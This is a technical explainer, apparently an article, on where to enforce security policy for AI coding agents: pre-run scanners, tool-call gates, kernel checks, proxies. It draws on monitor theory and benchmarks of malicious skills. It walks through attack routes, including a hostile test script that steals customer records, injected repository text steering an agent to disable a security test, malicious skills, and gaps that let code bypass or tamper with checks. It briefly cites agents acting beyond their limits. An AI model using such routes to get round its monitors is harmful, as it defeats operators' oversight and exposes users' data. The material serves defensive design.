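# Where to enforce security policy for AI agents: before execution, at runtime, and at privilege boundaries

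## The path from an agent's decision to its effect, and the three places to check it

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read and write files, run commands and call remote services, and it uses the results to choose its next step. This software, called the harness, keeps the session, offers the model a set of tools and carries out the actions the model proposes. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI run on developers' own machines, which also hold passwords, keys and private files. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Ring-0 by Default* that whatever the model outputs runs, by default, with the full authority of the user who started the agent. Approval prompts can narrow that authority, and so can a sandbox, which limits a program's access to files, the network and processes and enforces those limits from outside the program.

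A security policy for an agent is a set of rules about effects, such as which files it may read, which servers may receive data, and which programs may start. To enforce the rules, some component must check actions against them, and it can do so in three places. It can inspect code before any of it executes, examine calls while the agent and its programs are running, or check requests at a privilege boundary. A privilege boundary is a point where a request passes to a component with rights the requester lacks, such as the operating system kernel, a credential store, or a remote service.

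In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each reported frontier agents acting beyond their intended limits. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* cites those reports as a reason to care where security controls are placed. One objection to runtime checks is that they are useless once hostile code is executing. Whether that is true depends on the type of runtime check, and the differences are easiest to see by following a single action.

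### One action from start to finish

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a repository, and the agent begins by running the repository's test script. An attacker has hidden malicious code in that script. When the tests run, the code reads a file of customer records elsewhere on the machine and tries to send them to an outside server.

This example is invented, but Joos and Pradel (2026) built and ran very similar attacks in *AgentBouncer*. They took real bug-fixing tasks and added scripts whose payload executed when the agent ran the tests or imported the project. They also attacked through text in the task description, a tool that did more than its description stated, and scripts already on the machine. Against an agent with no defence, 99.41% of their 340 attacks took effect.

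The action starts as text. The harness sends the model the task, the history and descriptions of the available tools, and the model returns a tool call, a structured request for the harness to do something. Here the request is to run the test script in a shell, but it has not yet affected the machine.

The harness then decides whether to comply. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness in which a function takes the tool, its arguments, the session state and the active policy, and returns one of three answers: allow, deny, or prompt (ask a person). A component that makes this decision for one proposed tool call is called a gate. In the example, the gate receives a routine command to run a project's tests. The customer file does not appear in the command, because the model had no information that the file was involved.

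Once the gate allows the call, the harness starts a shell, which starts the test runner. The test runner loads the repository's files, and the hostile code in them runs with the same rights as the processes around it. The model is not involved again until the output comes back.

To reach the disk or the network, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The hostile code needs one to open the customer file and another to connect to the outside server. Joos and Pradel reduce each request to an operation, a resource and, for files, an access mode. Opening the customer file, for example, becomes the operation "open", the file's path and the mode "read". These requests are concrete and hard to disguise, but even a simple utility makes a large number of them, and nearly all are harmless.

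The last step happens at the network. At the level of system calls, a connection shows only an IP address and a port, and encryption usually hides the content, so installing a package and stealing a file can look the same. AgentBouncer therefore refuses every outbound connection except those to its own proxy, which decrypts web traffic and recovers the address, the type of request and the body. If the customer records sat behind a remote service, the hostile code would also need a credential, which could be kept out of its reach. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a monitor that can add a credential to a web request on the server side, after the policy has allowed it.

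| Point on the path | What a check there receives in the example | Place of enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repository files, before the run | The text of the test script | Before execution (pre-run check) |
| Tool call in the harness | A command that runs the tests | Runtime (gate) |
| Function call inside the test process | A request to open a file or a connection, with its arguments | Runtime (in-process interception) |
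| System call at the kernel | The path of the customer file, then an address and port | Runtime and privilege boundary |
| Proxy, credential store or remote service | The destination, the content of the request, the identity behind it | Runtime and privilege boundary |

Information about an action's purpose is richest near the agent's decision, and information about its effects is most complete near the effects themselves. The weakness of checking near the decision, according to *Kairos* (2026), is that a monitor where the harness dispatches tools receives only the actions an agent declares. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) accordingly advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, but controls placed there have less context. A kernel that receives a request to open a file, for example, has no record of what the developer asked for. Joos and Pradel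 therefore have to pass the task, the tool call and the model's stated reason down to the point where a second language model judges the system call.

### Two meanings of "before execution"

Much of the confusion about these places comes from the phrase "before execution". A scanner that reads the test script before anyone runs it works before execution. So does a gate that stops a tool call before the harness carries it out, although the agent may have been running for an hour by then. In a single passage, *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) accurately describes its method both as runtime monitoring and as intercepting tool calls before they execute.

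The terms in the table avoid the problem. A pre-run check inspects code, a package or a skill (a packaged set of instructions and scripts for an agent) before any of it executes. A gate decides on one proposed tool call, and it is a runtime check because the agent is already running. A pre-run check can inspect the hostile code but has to predict what it will do, whereas a gate receives the exact command but, in the running example, has no access to the code behind it.

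Some controls act even later. Joos and Pradel compared their system with one that watches events and kills the offending process after it has acted. In one of their cases, the other system correctly flagged the deletion of a system file, but the file was already gone. Such a control would also fail the customer in the example, because nobody can recall data that has reached someone else's server.

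### The time of a check and its protection are separate questions

A system call check is both a runtime check, because the program is already running, and a check at a privilege boundary, because the kernel has rights the program lacks and the program cannot rewrite the kernel. In AgentBouncer, the kernel holds each relevant system call and passes it to a separate supervising process before acting on it. A denied call fails with an ordinary permission error. The tools run in a container apart from the supervisor, so the code being checked cannot access the supervisor.

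"Runtime" describes when a check happens, while "privilege boundary" describes who can interfere with it, and the two vary independently. Hostile code in a repository can't reach a scanner on a company server, but the scanner finishes before that code runs. In-process interception, which places a check inside the running program's own process, acts at the right moment and has the full arguments, but it shares that process with the code it is meant to restrain. How much this matters is disputed. The objection that runtime checks are useless against executing hostile code is about protection. It clearly applies to a check that the hostile code can modify or skip, but it doesn't apply to the kernel merely because the kernel also acts at runtime.

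A gate has some protection against the model because the model can only send it text. But a program that the gate has let through may be able to alter the harness's files or settings if it runs under the same user account as the harness, with nothing separating them. NVIDIA similarly argues that a harness designed for customisation, where plugins can replace core behaviour, cannot reliably enforce rules against its own modification.

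### A steered model and hostile code are different threats

"Hostile logic" can mean either instructions that steer a model or a program. People discussing enforcement often switch between the two meanings, but where to enforce policy depends on which one they mean.

OpenAI's guide gives an example of steering. A developer asks a coding agent to fix a parser bug, and text in the repository instructs the agent to install an unapproved dependency and disable a security test. The text may manipulate the model, but the harness, tools and operating system are not compromised. The attacker can act only through the model's tool calls, so a gate that receives every call has a chance to block the harmful ones. Jin and colleagues design for roughly this situation. They treat the language model as an unreliable component that an attacker may manipulate, trust the host application and the enforcement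 code, and do not defend against a fully compromised operating system account.

The test script is a case of hostile code. The model did nothing wrong by running the tests, as a careful programmer would. The attack is in a program that already has the agent's rights, which is close to the compromised account that Jin and colleagues exclude. The record of prompts and tool calls may contain no sign of it. Joos and Pradel show this with a tool that checks a patch, as advertised, but also deletes a system file. Two defences that judged only prompts and tool calls let it through. Another avoided the attack only because it refused 31 of 39 benign tool calls, so the agent never reached the tool. With that many false denials, or refusals of legitimate actions, the agent could not finish its task.

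An attacker can also combine the threats by using injected text to make the agent run a malicious script already on the machine, one of the four routes Joos and Pradel tested. But a control's success against steering doesn't show that it can stop hostile code. Operating systems are designed on the assumption that any running program may be hostile, whereas Li and colleagues argue that agent products were developed with the model treated as a cooperative component.

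### What a check must satisfy before anyone relies on it

The problem of hostile programs has been known for more than fifty years. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported that existing systems could not safely allow it. Their designers had built controls to contain accidents and dismissed the idea that someone with legitimate access would write a program to seize control, which is the same kind of threat a hostile test script poses.

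Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a component that compares every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs with a list of what it is authorised to do. He set three requirements for any implementation:

1. It must be tamper-proof.
2. It must always be invoked.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

Anderson reasoned from the second requirement that any programs exempt from the check become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two requirements themselves. This apparatus is now called the trusted computing base, meaning all the components that must work correctly for the policy to hold. For AgentBouncer, it includes the kernel, the installed system tools, the agent's own harness and the company serving the language model.

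Many agent defences fall short of these requirements. Rules written into a prompt meet none of them, according to Li and colleagues. AgentBouncer does much better on the first two, but a language model makes its harder decisions, and it is hard to see how anyone could test one completely. The third requirement is also hard for kernels to meet. Anderson rejected one operating system of his day partly because 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify, and a modern general-purpose kernel is far larger. The requirements are best treated as matters of degree, since hardly anything in use satisfies all of them.

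Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), restated the second requirement as a design principle called complete mediation, under which the system must check every access to every object for authority (passage reproduced in Levchenko's 2017 lecture slides, *Principles*). This is easier to claim than to achieve. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a system that governs agents' tools from inside a kernel, first claimed to mediate 100% of 123 paths, then withdrew the claim after a new count found 43 of 59 paths mediated. Li and colleagues found the same kind of gap in commercial products. Access checks sat in individual tools, so when one tool refused access to a file, the refusal did not apply to the agent's other routes to that file. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) explicitly assumes that whoever deploys the system shuts off alternative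 paths. A check's coverage is the share of an agent's possible routes to an effect that cross that check, and *guardscope* (2026) measures it by comparing a control's decision records with events at the kernel.

Complete mediation does not ensure that the rules are good. In the running example, an ordinary kernel checks the request to open the customer file, finds that the developer's account may read it, and allows the read, so the attack advances even though every access was checked. The kernel's rules lack least privilege, Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. Running a test suite rarely requires customer records. When tests do need sensitive data, a weaker goal is what Saltzer and Schroeder call confinement, which lets a borrowed program use the data but not release it. Least privilege would stop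 the hostile code from opening the file, and confinement would stop it from sending the data over the network.

### The gap between check and use

A check covers only the state at the time it runs, and the action takes effect later. If the state changes in between, the approval no longer matches what the agent acts on. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes this failure as acting on a stale copy of validated state. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied it in agents that validate a file or a service's response, which somebody then modifies before the agent uses it. They built a benchmark of 66 user tasks and tried three countermeasures, which together lowered the rate of such vulnerabilities in executed runs only from 12% to 8%.

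The gap is widest for a pre-run check. Hours after a scan approves the test script, a new commit may change it, or the script may fetch a dependency that the scan never covered. A gate shortens the gap, but the approved command still only names a script, whose contents can change before it runs. Checks at the system call reopen the gap when they cache decisions to save time. AgentBouncer reuses its decisions within a single run, on the assumption that they stay valid while the task is fixed, and it can extend one approval to everything in a folder. Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism about cached decisions because any change in authority means updating all of them.

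Checking each system call as it is made leaves very little time for anything to change before the call runs, but it cannot undo an earlier approval. Once the kernel has let the test script read the customer file, the records are in the script's memory, and only a check on the outgoing connection can still keep them on the machine.

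## Sorting security rules by where they can be decided

The rules for containing the hostile test script need different kinds of information. A single request to the kernel shows that a program has tried to open the customer file. Deciding whether the agent ran the tests before committing its work requires a record of what happened earlier in the session, and deciding whether it had good reason to read customer records requires knowing what the developer asked for. Even a well-protected check can't decide a rule without the necessary information, so it makes sense to sort the rules by the information they need before choosing the checks.

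Much of the theory behind this sorting dates from 2000 to 2006 and concerns ordinary programs. *VIGIL* (2026), which enforces rules about agent skills, and *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) apply this theory to agents that use tools.

### What a monitor can decide from a single run

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and operating system kernels are examples. Such a monitor can base its decisions on the steps the program has taken so far and the one it is about to take, but not on what the program will do later or would have done with different input.

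Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce with so little information. Suppose the monitor applies a test to the run so far and stops the program if the run fails. The rule then has to meet three conditions:

1. It must concern each run on its own, so that a program obeys the rule exactly when every run it could produce passes the test.
2. A run that has failed must stay failed, whatever comes next. The program might halt at any moment, so the monitor can't let a violation pass in the hope that a later step will repair it.
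3. Every violation must show up after a finite number of steps, because a monitor never reaches the end of an endless run.

Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties, and they have the form "this bad thing never happens". Access control qualifies, since the bad thing is a forbidden operation. The rule "the agent must eventually delete its temporary copies of customer records" doesn't qualify, because the agent could always delete them later, so no partial run proves a violation. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block every action except delivering the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can choose to do nothing.

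A monitor may need to remember earlier events. Schneider gives the example of a rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. Its monitor has two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". The first read moves it into the second state, where it refuses every attempt to send. Basin (2012) also counts history-based access control, which grants or refuses requests according to earlier events, among the rules a monitor can enforce. But Schneider warns that the formal rule matches the intended one only if the monitor recognises every way of reading a file or sending a message, some of which may be hard to find.

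If several monitors each enforce one safety property on the same program, together they enforce all of them. An operator can therefore split a policy into separate rules and give each to the component best placed to decide it.

Monitors that can do more than stop a program can enforce more policies. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses monitors that can also suppress a program's actions or insert new ones, and models them as edit automata. Such a monitor can hold back a series of actions while the program continues as if they had happened, then release them once the whole series turns out to be acceptable. For example, it could hold an agent's edits in a staging area and apply them to the repository only after the tests pass. Until then, the series breaks the rule that every change must come with passing tests, but a later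 step repairs the violation. Under Schneider's second condition, a monitor that can only stop the program can't enforce a rule that allows such repairs.

The extra power depends on the monitor being able to fake the action. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor can't fake sending an email and then wait for the reply before deciding whether to send it. An agent's network traffic often poses the same problem, because the program needs a real answer before it can continue. Holding actions back therefore works better for files than for connections to other people's servers.

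### What reading or rewriting the program adds

Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, compared monitors with mechanisms that work on the program's text before it runs.

Static analysis reads a program and must accept or reject it in finite time. The rules it can enforce exactly are therefore the decidable ones, for which some algorithm always gives the right answer for every program. "The program stops within 100 steps" is decidable because a program can read only a limited amount of input in 100 steps, so the analyser can try every possibility. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that "the program eventually stops" is undecidable. A static analyser can still enforce a stricter rule, such as stopping within 100 steps, but then it also rejects programs that eventually stop but take longer.

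The rule "this script never sends data to an outside server" is also undecidable for arbitrary scripts. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a rule that a program must never write to a disk's boot sector. Predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever do so is as hard as predicting whether it will ever stop. A monitor can enforce the rule without that prediction by waiting until the program is about to write to the boot sector and then blocking the write.

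Monitors can therefore enforce a wider class of rules, which theorists call co-recursively enumerable. If a program can violate such a rule, a search through all its possible runs will find a violation in finite time, but if the program obeys the rule, the search might go on forever. The boot sector rule is in this class because the search would eventually find any forbidden write, but might never be able to confirm that there are none.

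Hamlen and colleagues found that this class is only an upper bound, because it includes rules that a monitor would enforce too late. In one of their examples, a service lends a resource to one program at a time and can't take it back. When a program signals that it has finished, the service lends the resource to the next one, and the first program must never use it again. A monitor will detect a violation when it happens, but by then two programs have the resource. To prevent this, the monitor would have to predict, at the time of the signal, whether the program would use the resource again. An operator who gives an agent a password that nobody can revoke and relies on the agent to stop using it has much the same problem.

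Program rewriting changes a program before it runs. The rewritten program must obey the rule, and if the original already obeyed it, the new version must behave equivalently. Hamlen and colleagues illustrate this with a file whose existence must stay secret. An untrusted program obeys the rule if it behaves exactly as it would have without the file. No monitor can enforce that, because it would have to compare the actual run with one that never happened. A rewriter can enforce it without that comparison by replacing the program's request for a directory listing with one that leaves the file out. Programs that would have ignored the file then behave as before, and the others run as if it didn't exist. A sandbox that exposes only the project folder works on a similar principle, although it changes the program's surroundings instead of its code.

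However, rewriting can't enforce every rule that an outside monitor can, because the checks it adds become part of the program and must obey the rule themselves. Hamlen's lecture slides, *Enforceability Theory*, give the example of a program that must neither print a secret stored at a certain address nor read that address. A monitor outside the program could read the secret and compare it with the output, but a check inside the program would break the rule by reading it.

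### Why the theory is silent about tampering

A monitor that can read the program can enforce every rule that static analysis can. Static analysis always finishes, so the monitor can run the same analysis before letting the program run, and block the program if it doesn't pass.

Engram and Ligatti, in *Through the Lens of Code Granularity*, built this idea into a working system for Java programs that can analyse a whole program as it starts or a single method just before it executes. In one of their examples, a method opens a file and then takes one of two branches, only one of which closes it. A static analyser has to consider both branches, so it reports a possible fault. If the check runs when the method is called, it can use the actual arguments to rule out the branch the program won't take and allow a harmless call.

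For agents, the monitor's advantage over pre-run analysis is smaller in practice than in theory. Hamlen and colleagues assume that the analyser and the monitor receive the same information, and they note that monitors in real kernels do little analysis of program text. When the agent runs the test script, the kernel usually loads a language interpreter, which then opens the script as a file. A pre-run check that reads the repository may therefore decide rules that the kernel in practice can't. It also finds a violation before work starts, whereas a monitor may find it halfway through, leaving someone to undo the work already done.

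The proofs concern only what scanners and runtime checks can each decide, so they don't show that runtime checks are more secure. They assume that the monitor is intact. In the model of Hamlen and colleagues, the program can't avoid recording its relevant actions for the monitor. Schneider explicitly assumes that the monitor's input matches what the program does and that the program can't alter the monitor. He relies on complete mediation for the first and isolation for the second. Ligatti and colleagues also list as a standard assumption that the program can't bypass or corrupt its monitor.

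So the theorems can't settle the claim that runtime checks are useless once hostile code is executing, because the claim contradicts one of their assumptions. That assumption is hardest to defend for rewriting, which puts the checks inside the hostile program.

### Why no single run shows that a secret leaked

"Customer data must not leak" fails Schneider's first condition, so it is not a safety property, even though a leak seems like the kind of bad thing a safety property rules out. Suppose two versions of the test script each read the customer file and then send one word to an outside server. The first always sends "passed". The second sends "passed" if a particular person is in the file and "failed" if not. When that person is in the file, a monitor observes the same events from both versions, but only the second reveals anything about the customers. They differ only in what they would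 have sent if that person had not been in the file.

Schneider therefore concludes that no execution monitor can exactly enforce the rule that information must not flow from one place to another. Theorists call rules about sets of runs hyperproperties, a concept that *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) credits to Clarkson and Schneider. That paper treats agent guardrails as execution monitors and concludes that they cannot enforce rules relating several runs.

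Stopping some runs can even create a leak. If a script sends "passed" or "failed" at random, the message reveals nothing about the file to the server. But if a monitor stopped every run in which the random word was wrong, the remaining messages would accurately describe the file. By contrast, removing runs from a program can never make it violate a safety property.

Monitors that claim to prevent leaks actually enforce a stricter rule that does concern single runs. They often do this by tracking data flow conservatively. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that enforces agents' rules from inside the kernel and can track data this way using labels. A process that reads a secret file gets a label, the label spreads to whatever the process starts or writes to, and a rule can block any labelled process from connecting to the network. Such a rule would stop both versions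 of the test script, including the harmless one. It would also stop a legitimate test suite that loaded customer records and then tried to download a dependency.

These false denials result from deciding the matter from a single run. They tend to get worse over time because ActPlane's labels accumulate by default, so a long session can leave much of what the agent touches restricted. Tracking whole files and processes instead of individual bytes keeps the overhead low but makes the tracking less precise. Labels also follow only the flows that the system observes, and Zheng and colleagues place side channels (indirect signals such as timing) outside its scope. Schneider gives the extreme case of a substitute rule, which stops the leaks by forbidding every run.

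### The rules that projects actually write

Zheng and colleagues also studied which kinds of rules occur in practice. In May 2026, they collected instruction files for coding agents, named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, from 64 popular public repositories. They extracted 2,116 statements from these files. Of these, 1,361 were policies, meaning they required, forbade or set conditions on something the agent does. They sorted the policies by what a check would need to decide them.

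| What a check needs | Share of the 1,361 policies | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The meaning of the agent's words or reasoning | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
| The contents of files | 38% | Prefer one way of declaring variables to another |
| One system event | 29% | Never push directly to the main branch |
| A history of events | 16% | Run the full test suite before committing |

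Zheng and colleagues call the policies in every row except the top one "system-observable", and these make up 83% of the total. That 83% includes the rules about file contents, which they leave to linters and other code analysis tools. They try to enforce only the 607 policies in the bottom two rows, about 45% of the total, through operating system events.

A rule about one event is the simplest kind of safety property. The monitor checks each event against a list of forbidden ones and needs no memory. Rules about history are harder, partly because order usually matters. Hamlen and colleagues discuss a limited monitor, which Fong studied in 2004, that records which events have occurred but not their order. It could not usefully enforce "run the tests before committing", because its record is the same whether the agent tests and then edits or edits and then tests. The monitor needs a flag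 that a successful test run sets and every later edit clears, and ActPlane can express the rule this way. The flag shows only that the test command finished successfully, so somebody still has to judge whether the tests were any good.

History rules are a minority, but 81% of the repositories had at least one, and the same kind of rule matters for security. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a rule requiring earlier approval for an object before an agent takes an irreversible action on that same object. It reports that most defences that ship with agents evaluate individual tool calls or prompts, so they cannot connect the action to the approval. It also cautions that the more discriminating history rules can depend on parts of the record that an attacker can write to.

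A monitor also needs events in a form it can use. *Tether* (2026) compares several ways of writing one policy about uploads. If the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files, a history rule can forbid it to upload a file that it copied from a sensitive source and has not rewritten since. If the agent has only a general shell tool, each event is a string of command text, and the monitor can only approximate the rule. Hamlen and colleagues distinguish two reasons a mechanism may fail. It may lack the computing power to decide a rule, in which case a different mechanism might succeed with the same events, or it may be unable to see the events it needs, in which case no mechanism limited to the same visible events will do better.

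Of the study's 1,127 system-observable policies, 73.6% needed context from outside their text. For 64.2%, this was knowledge of the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite" or which folders hold "upstream source code", and for 9.4% it was knowledge of the current task, such as whether the user had approved a new dependency. The other 26.4% named every command and path a check would need. Among the history rules, 95% needed context, so the rules that require the most memory are also the least likely to be spelled out.

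These proportions are a rough guide. The sample consists of popular public repositories, with a preference for AI-agent projects, and many of the rules concern coding habits. A company's security policy would probably have a different mix, and counting rules doesn't show how much harm each would prevent. A pipeline built on language models assigned the categories, and human reviewers confirmed them for the 100 statements they checked. That check supports the broad pattern more than it supports small differences between categories. Some rules are also harder to classify than the categories suggest. Zheng and colleagues classify "data read from .env must not reach the network" as a history rule (a .env file usually holds passwords and keys), and a monitor can enforce a version that tracks labels on the data. Read strictly, though, the rule is about information flow, and the history of a single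 run can't settle whether it was followed.

### Four rules for the test script

In the running example, an operator might write these four rules to protect the customer file from the hostile test script.

| Rule | What decides it | Where a check can decide it | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The test script must not import a networking library | The text of the script | Pre-run check | Whether the script reaches the network in some other way |
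| No program the agent starts may open the customer file | One system call | Kernel | Whether a test has a legitimate need for the file |
| A program that has read customer records must not connect to an outside server | The earlier read and the present connection | Kernel, with a record of past events | Whether the connection would actually reveal anything |
| The agent may use customer records only if the bug requires it | The developer's request and the reason for the access | A person or a model, using judgement | Whether the judgement is correct |

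The rule about importing a library is a decidable substitute for "the script never uses the network". It adds no overhead while the script runs, but it covers only the text the scanner reads.

The best rule for most bug fixes is to forbid access to the customer file. This applies least privilege, and a monitor needs no memory to enforce it. When a test needs the records, the operator must instead rely on confinement through the rule about outside connections, which causes false denials because it depends on tracking data flow. An allowlist of approved servers would reduce the false denials but would also let data flow to those servers.

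No sequence of system calls can show whether fixing a bug requires customer records. But someone can often answer that question before the work begins and turn the answer into a rule the kernel can check. If the bug is in a date parser, the agent doesn't need the customer file, so the operator can block the file for the whole task. In ActPlane, Zheng and colleagues automate this step by having an agent read the repository and the task, then write concrete rules for the kernel to enforce. The rules are only as good as the agent's judgement, and a steered model might write weak ones. ActPlane therefore doesn't let the agent loosen any rule that was in force before it started. The operator still has to decide which rules are too important for the agent to write.

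## Checking code, packages and skills before they run

If an operator refuses the hostile test script before it starts, the script never touches the customer file and leaves nothing to clean up. Checks made after the script starts can't guarantee this. However, a pre-run check can rely only on the code's text and origin, and it can't restrict the code once it has been admitted.

The full procedure has four steps. The operator:

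1. establishes who published the code and fixes the exact version
2. scans it for hostile behaviour
3. limits the libraries or language features it may use
4. admits or refuses it.

### What needs checking, and when it first runs

Third-party packages are libraries from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A malicious package usually runs when someone installs or imports it (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026, *MalSkillBench*). A package therefore has to be checked before installation, because waiting until the program first uses it may be too late.

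A tool server is a program that offers extra tools to an agent. If it runs on the developer's machine, the operator can check it like any other package. If somebody else hosts it, the operator can scan only the tool definitions the server sends to the agent, which contain each tool's name, description and arguments. The operator cannot inspect the code behind those definitions, and its owner can change it at any time. *guardscope* lists scanning tool definitions among the functions of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit.

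Skills are harder to judge because they mix text with code. *No Attack Required* (2026) explains that the agent loads only a skill's name and description at startup. It reads the full instructions when a task matches the description, and opens the scripts only when it needs them. A skill can therefore contain both hostile instructions and hostile code, and either may go unused for weeks after a scan.

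Agents also write code themselves. This code has no publisher and no history, and the agent often runs it within seconds, so the check has to be automatic.

### Establishing where code came from

A publisher signs a package by using a private key to produce a signature over its contents. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the private key's holder signed exactly those contents. Pinning means recording the exact version to install, preferably with a cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the package changes. The installer then refuses anything that doesn't match. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) similarly ties approvals for an agent's actions to exact bytes.

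Neither method shows that the code is harmless, since a malicious publisher can sign packages too. But knowing who published the code can still help. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from public registries and found that two accounts had published 569 of them. Blocking them would have stopped 81% of the sample, at least until the attackers opened new accounts.

A pin has to cover everything that will run, including dependencies and bundled scripts, and the pinned files must not change afterward. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which malicious instructions led an agent to add hostile logic to a harmless installed skill. The proposed remedy was to make the skill's folder read-only while the agent runs.

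### How scanners judge code

A pattern scanner compares files with a list of rules for suspicious text or byte sequences. It is fast, but legitimate code often matches the same rules. Truong-Le and colleagues tested three open-source scanners on 80 malicious and 60 legitimate skills, none of which they had used to choose the scanners' settings. One scanner, YARA, raised an average of 106 alerts per legitimate skill and 60 per malicious one. With the threshold set at 11 alerts, it caught 73 of the 80 malicious skills but also flagged 49 of the 60 legitimate ones. Legitimate skills also download dependencies, read credentials and contact outside services, so these behaviors are weak evidence of malicious intent.

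Data-flow analysis follows values through a program. For the test script, it would check whether anything the script reads from the customer file can reach a function that sends data. It can therefore distinguish a script that sends the file's contents from one that reads the file and separately uses the network. A "sound" analysis covers every behaviour the program could have, so it should miss nothing within its model of the program. It also covers some behaviours the program couldn't have, which leads to false alarms.

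*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) presents an analyser of this kind, SkillFortify, that detected 250 of 270 malicious skills and flagged none of 270 benign ones. These figures are weaker evidence for data-flow analysis than they look, because pattern matching alone accounted for all 250 detections and the test's creators generated the benign skills specifically to contain nothing malicious. The paper acknowledges that skills from real installations would be a harder test.

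Model-based reviewers use a language model to read a skill's instructions and scripts together and judge whether its actions fit its stated purpose. Guo and colleagues argue that this fit usually separates malicious skills from legitimate ones, because the same command can be a normal setup step in one skill and an attack in another. Mecca, Verna and colleagues (2026) report in *SkillSecurer* that their reviewer found every malicious instruction in their tests. But another part of the same system wrote those instructions, so real attackers may do things the tests didn't cover. An attacker who writes a skill can also try to steer a model-based reviewer through the text it reads.

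Some systems also run the code in a sandbox before anyone approves it. This stretches the definition of a pre-run check because the code does execute, but it executes away from the developer's machine. Truong-Le and colleagues measured how much a sandbox run helps by giving the same model-based reviewer different evidence about the same 140 skills.

| Evidence given to the reviewer | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Honest skills flagged (of 60) |
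| --- | --- | --- |
| Skill contents | 54 | 21 |
| Contents and pattern matches | 28 | 3 |
| Contents and trial run | 63 | 5 |
| Contents, pattern matches and trial run | 68 | 5 |

The trial run helped most. But each run lasted at most 300 seconds, and a language model chose which permitted actions to attempt, so hostile code could easily stay inactive. Truong-Le and colleagues warn that a run with no malicious action isn't enough to call a skill safe. Trial runs also give less evidence about attacks that consist only of instructions. When Guo and colleagues verified such attacks in a sandbox, they found no trace in the system calls and had to rely on a model's judgement.

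### How far to trust a detection rate

Guo and colleagues ran one of the largest comparisons, with 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. A language model generated most of the malicious skills, and the researchers kept only those that behaved as intended when an agent used them in a sandbox. The benign skills were the most downloaded ones on ClawHub, a public marketplace.

None of the 12 scanner configurations tested combined a high detection rate with few false alarms. Sentry Skill Scanner, using a language model, caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but flagged 937 of the 4,000 harmless ones. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus engines, flagged only 4 harmless skills but caught just 21.6% of the malicious ones. Among the tools that Guo and colleagues borrowed from package security and prompt-injection defence, those with high detection rates also flagged far too many harmless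 skills, in the worst case 3,979.

The same scanner can also score very differently in different tests. Without its optional language model, Cisco Skill Scanner caught 91% of malicious skills and flagged 55% of benign ones in Truong-Le and colleagues' test, but caught 36% and flagged 10% in Guo and colleagues' test. The samples differed, and Truong-Le and colleagues counted a single alert as a detection.

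*MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a classifier's score can depend on the sample of skills. The benchmark combines 9,740 skills from 13 public sources. The best of the simple text classifiers trained to detect malicious skills scored 0.932 out of 1 when the skills were split at random into training and test sets, but only 0.665 when the test skills came from sources absent from the training data. In the second test, it caught 95.6% of the malicious skills but also flagged 62.4% of the benign ones, which suggests that it had partly learned to recognise where skills came from.

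Scanners often disagree about whether a skill is safe. *Context Matters* (2026) compared the verdicts of five scanners on the same 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but 6,032 of those were flagged by only one scanner. An operator who refused every flagged skill would lose 31% of all the skills, while one who required two scanners to agree would let through 72% of the flagged ones. The comparison doesn't show which scanners were right.

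### Why most refusals can be mistakes

Even a good scanner makes many mistakes when hostile code is rare, and confirmed malicious skills seem to be rare. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) describes a search of 98,380 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, about one in 630.

Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 skills, of which 200 are malicious, and a scanner flags 90% of the malicious skills and 10% of the benign ones. If the marketplace refuses every flagged skill, it stops 180 malicious skills and lets 20 through. It also refuses 9,980 of the 99,800 benign skills, so only about one refusal in 56 is correct.

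The table applies the same arithmetic to rates from the two scanner studies. **The marketplace and all the resulting counts are illustrative.**

| Scanner | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Hostile skills admitted (of 200) | Honest skills refused (of 99,800) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented scanner | 90% | 10% | 20 | 9,980 |
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% | 3 | 23,378 |
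| Full system of Truong-Le and colleagues | 85% | 8.3% | 30 | 8,317 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 157 | 100 |

These counts assume that benchmark rates would hold across a whole marketplace, which is doubtful. The 8.3%, for example, comes from only 60 honest skills, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 4% and 18%. Neither study independently verified every skill it counted as honest, so a few of the apparent false alarms may be real detections.

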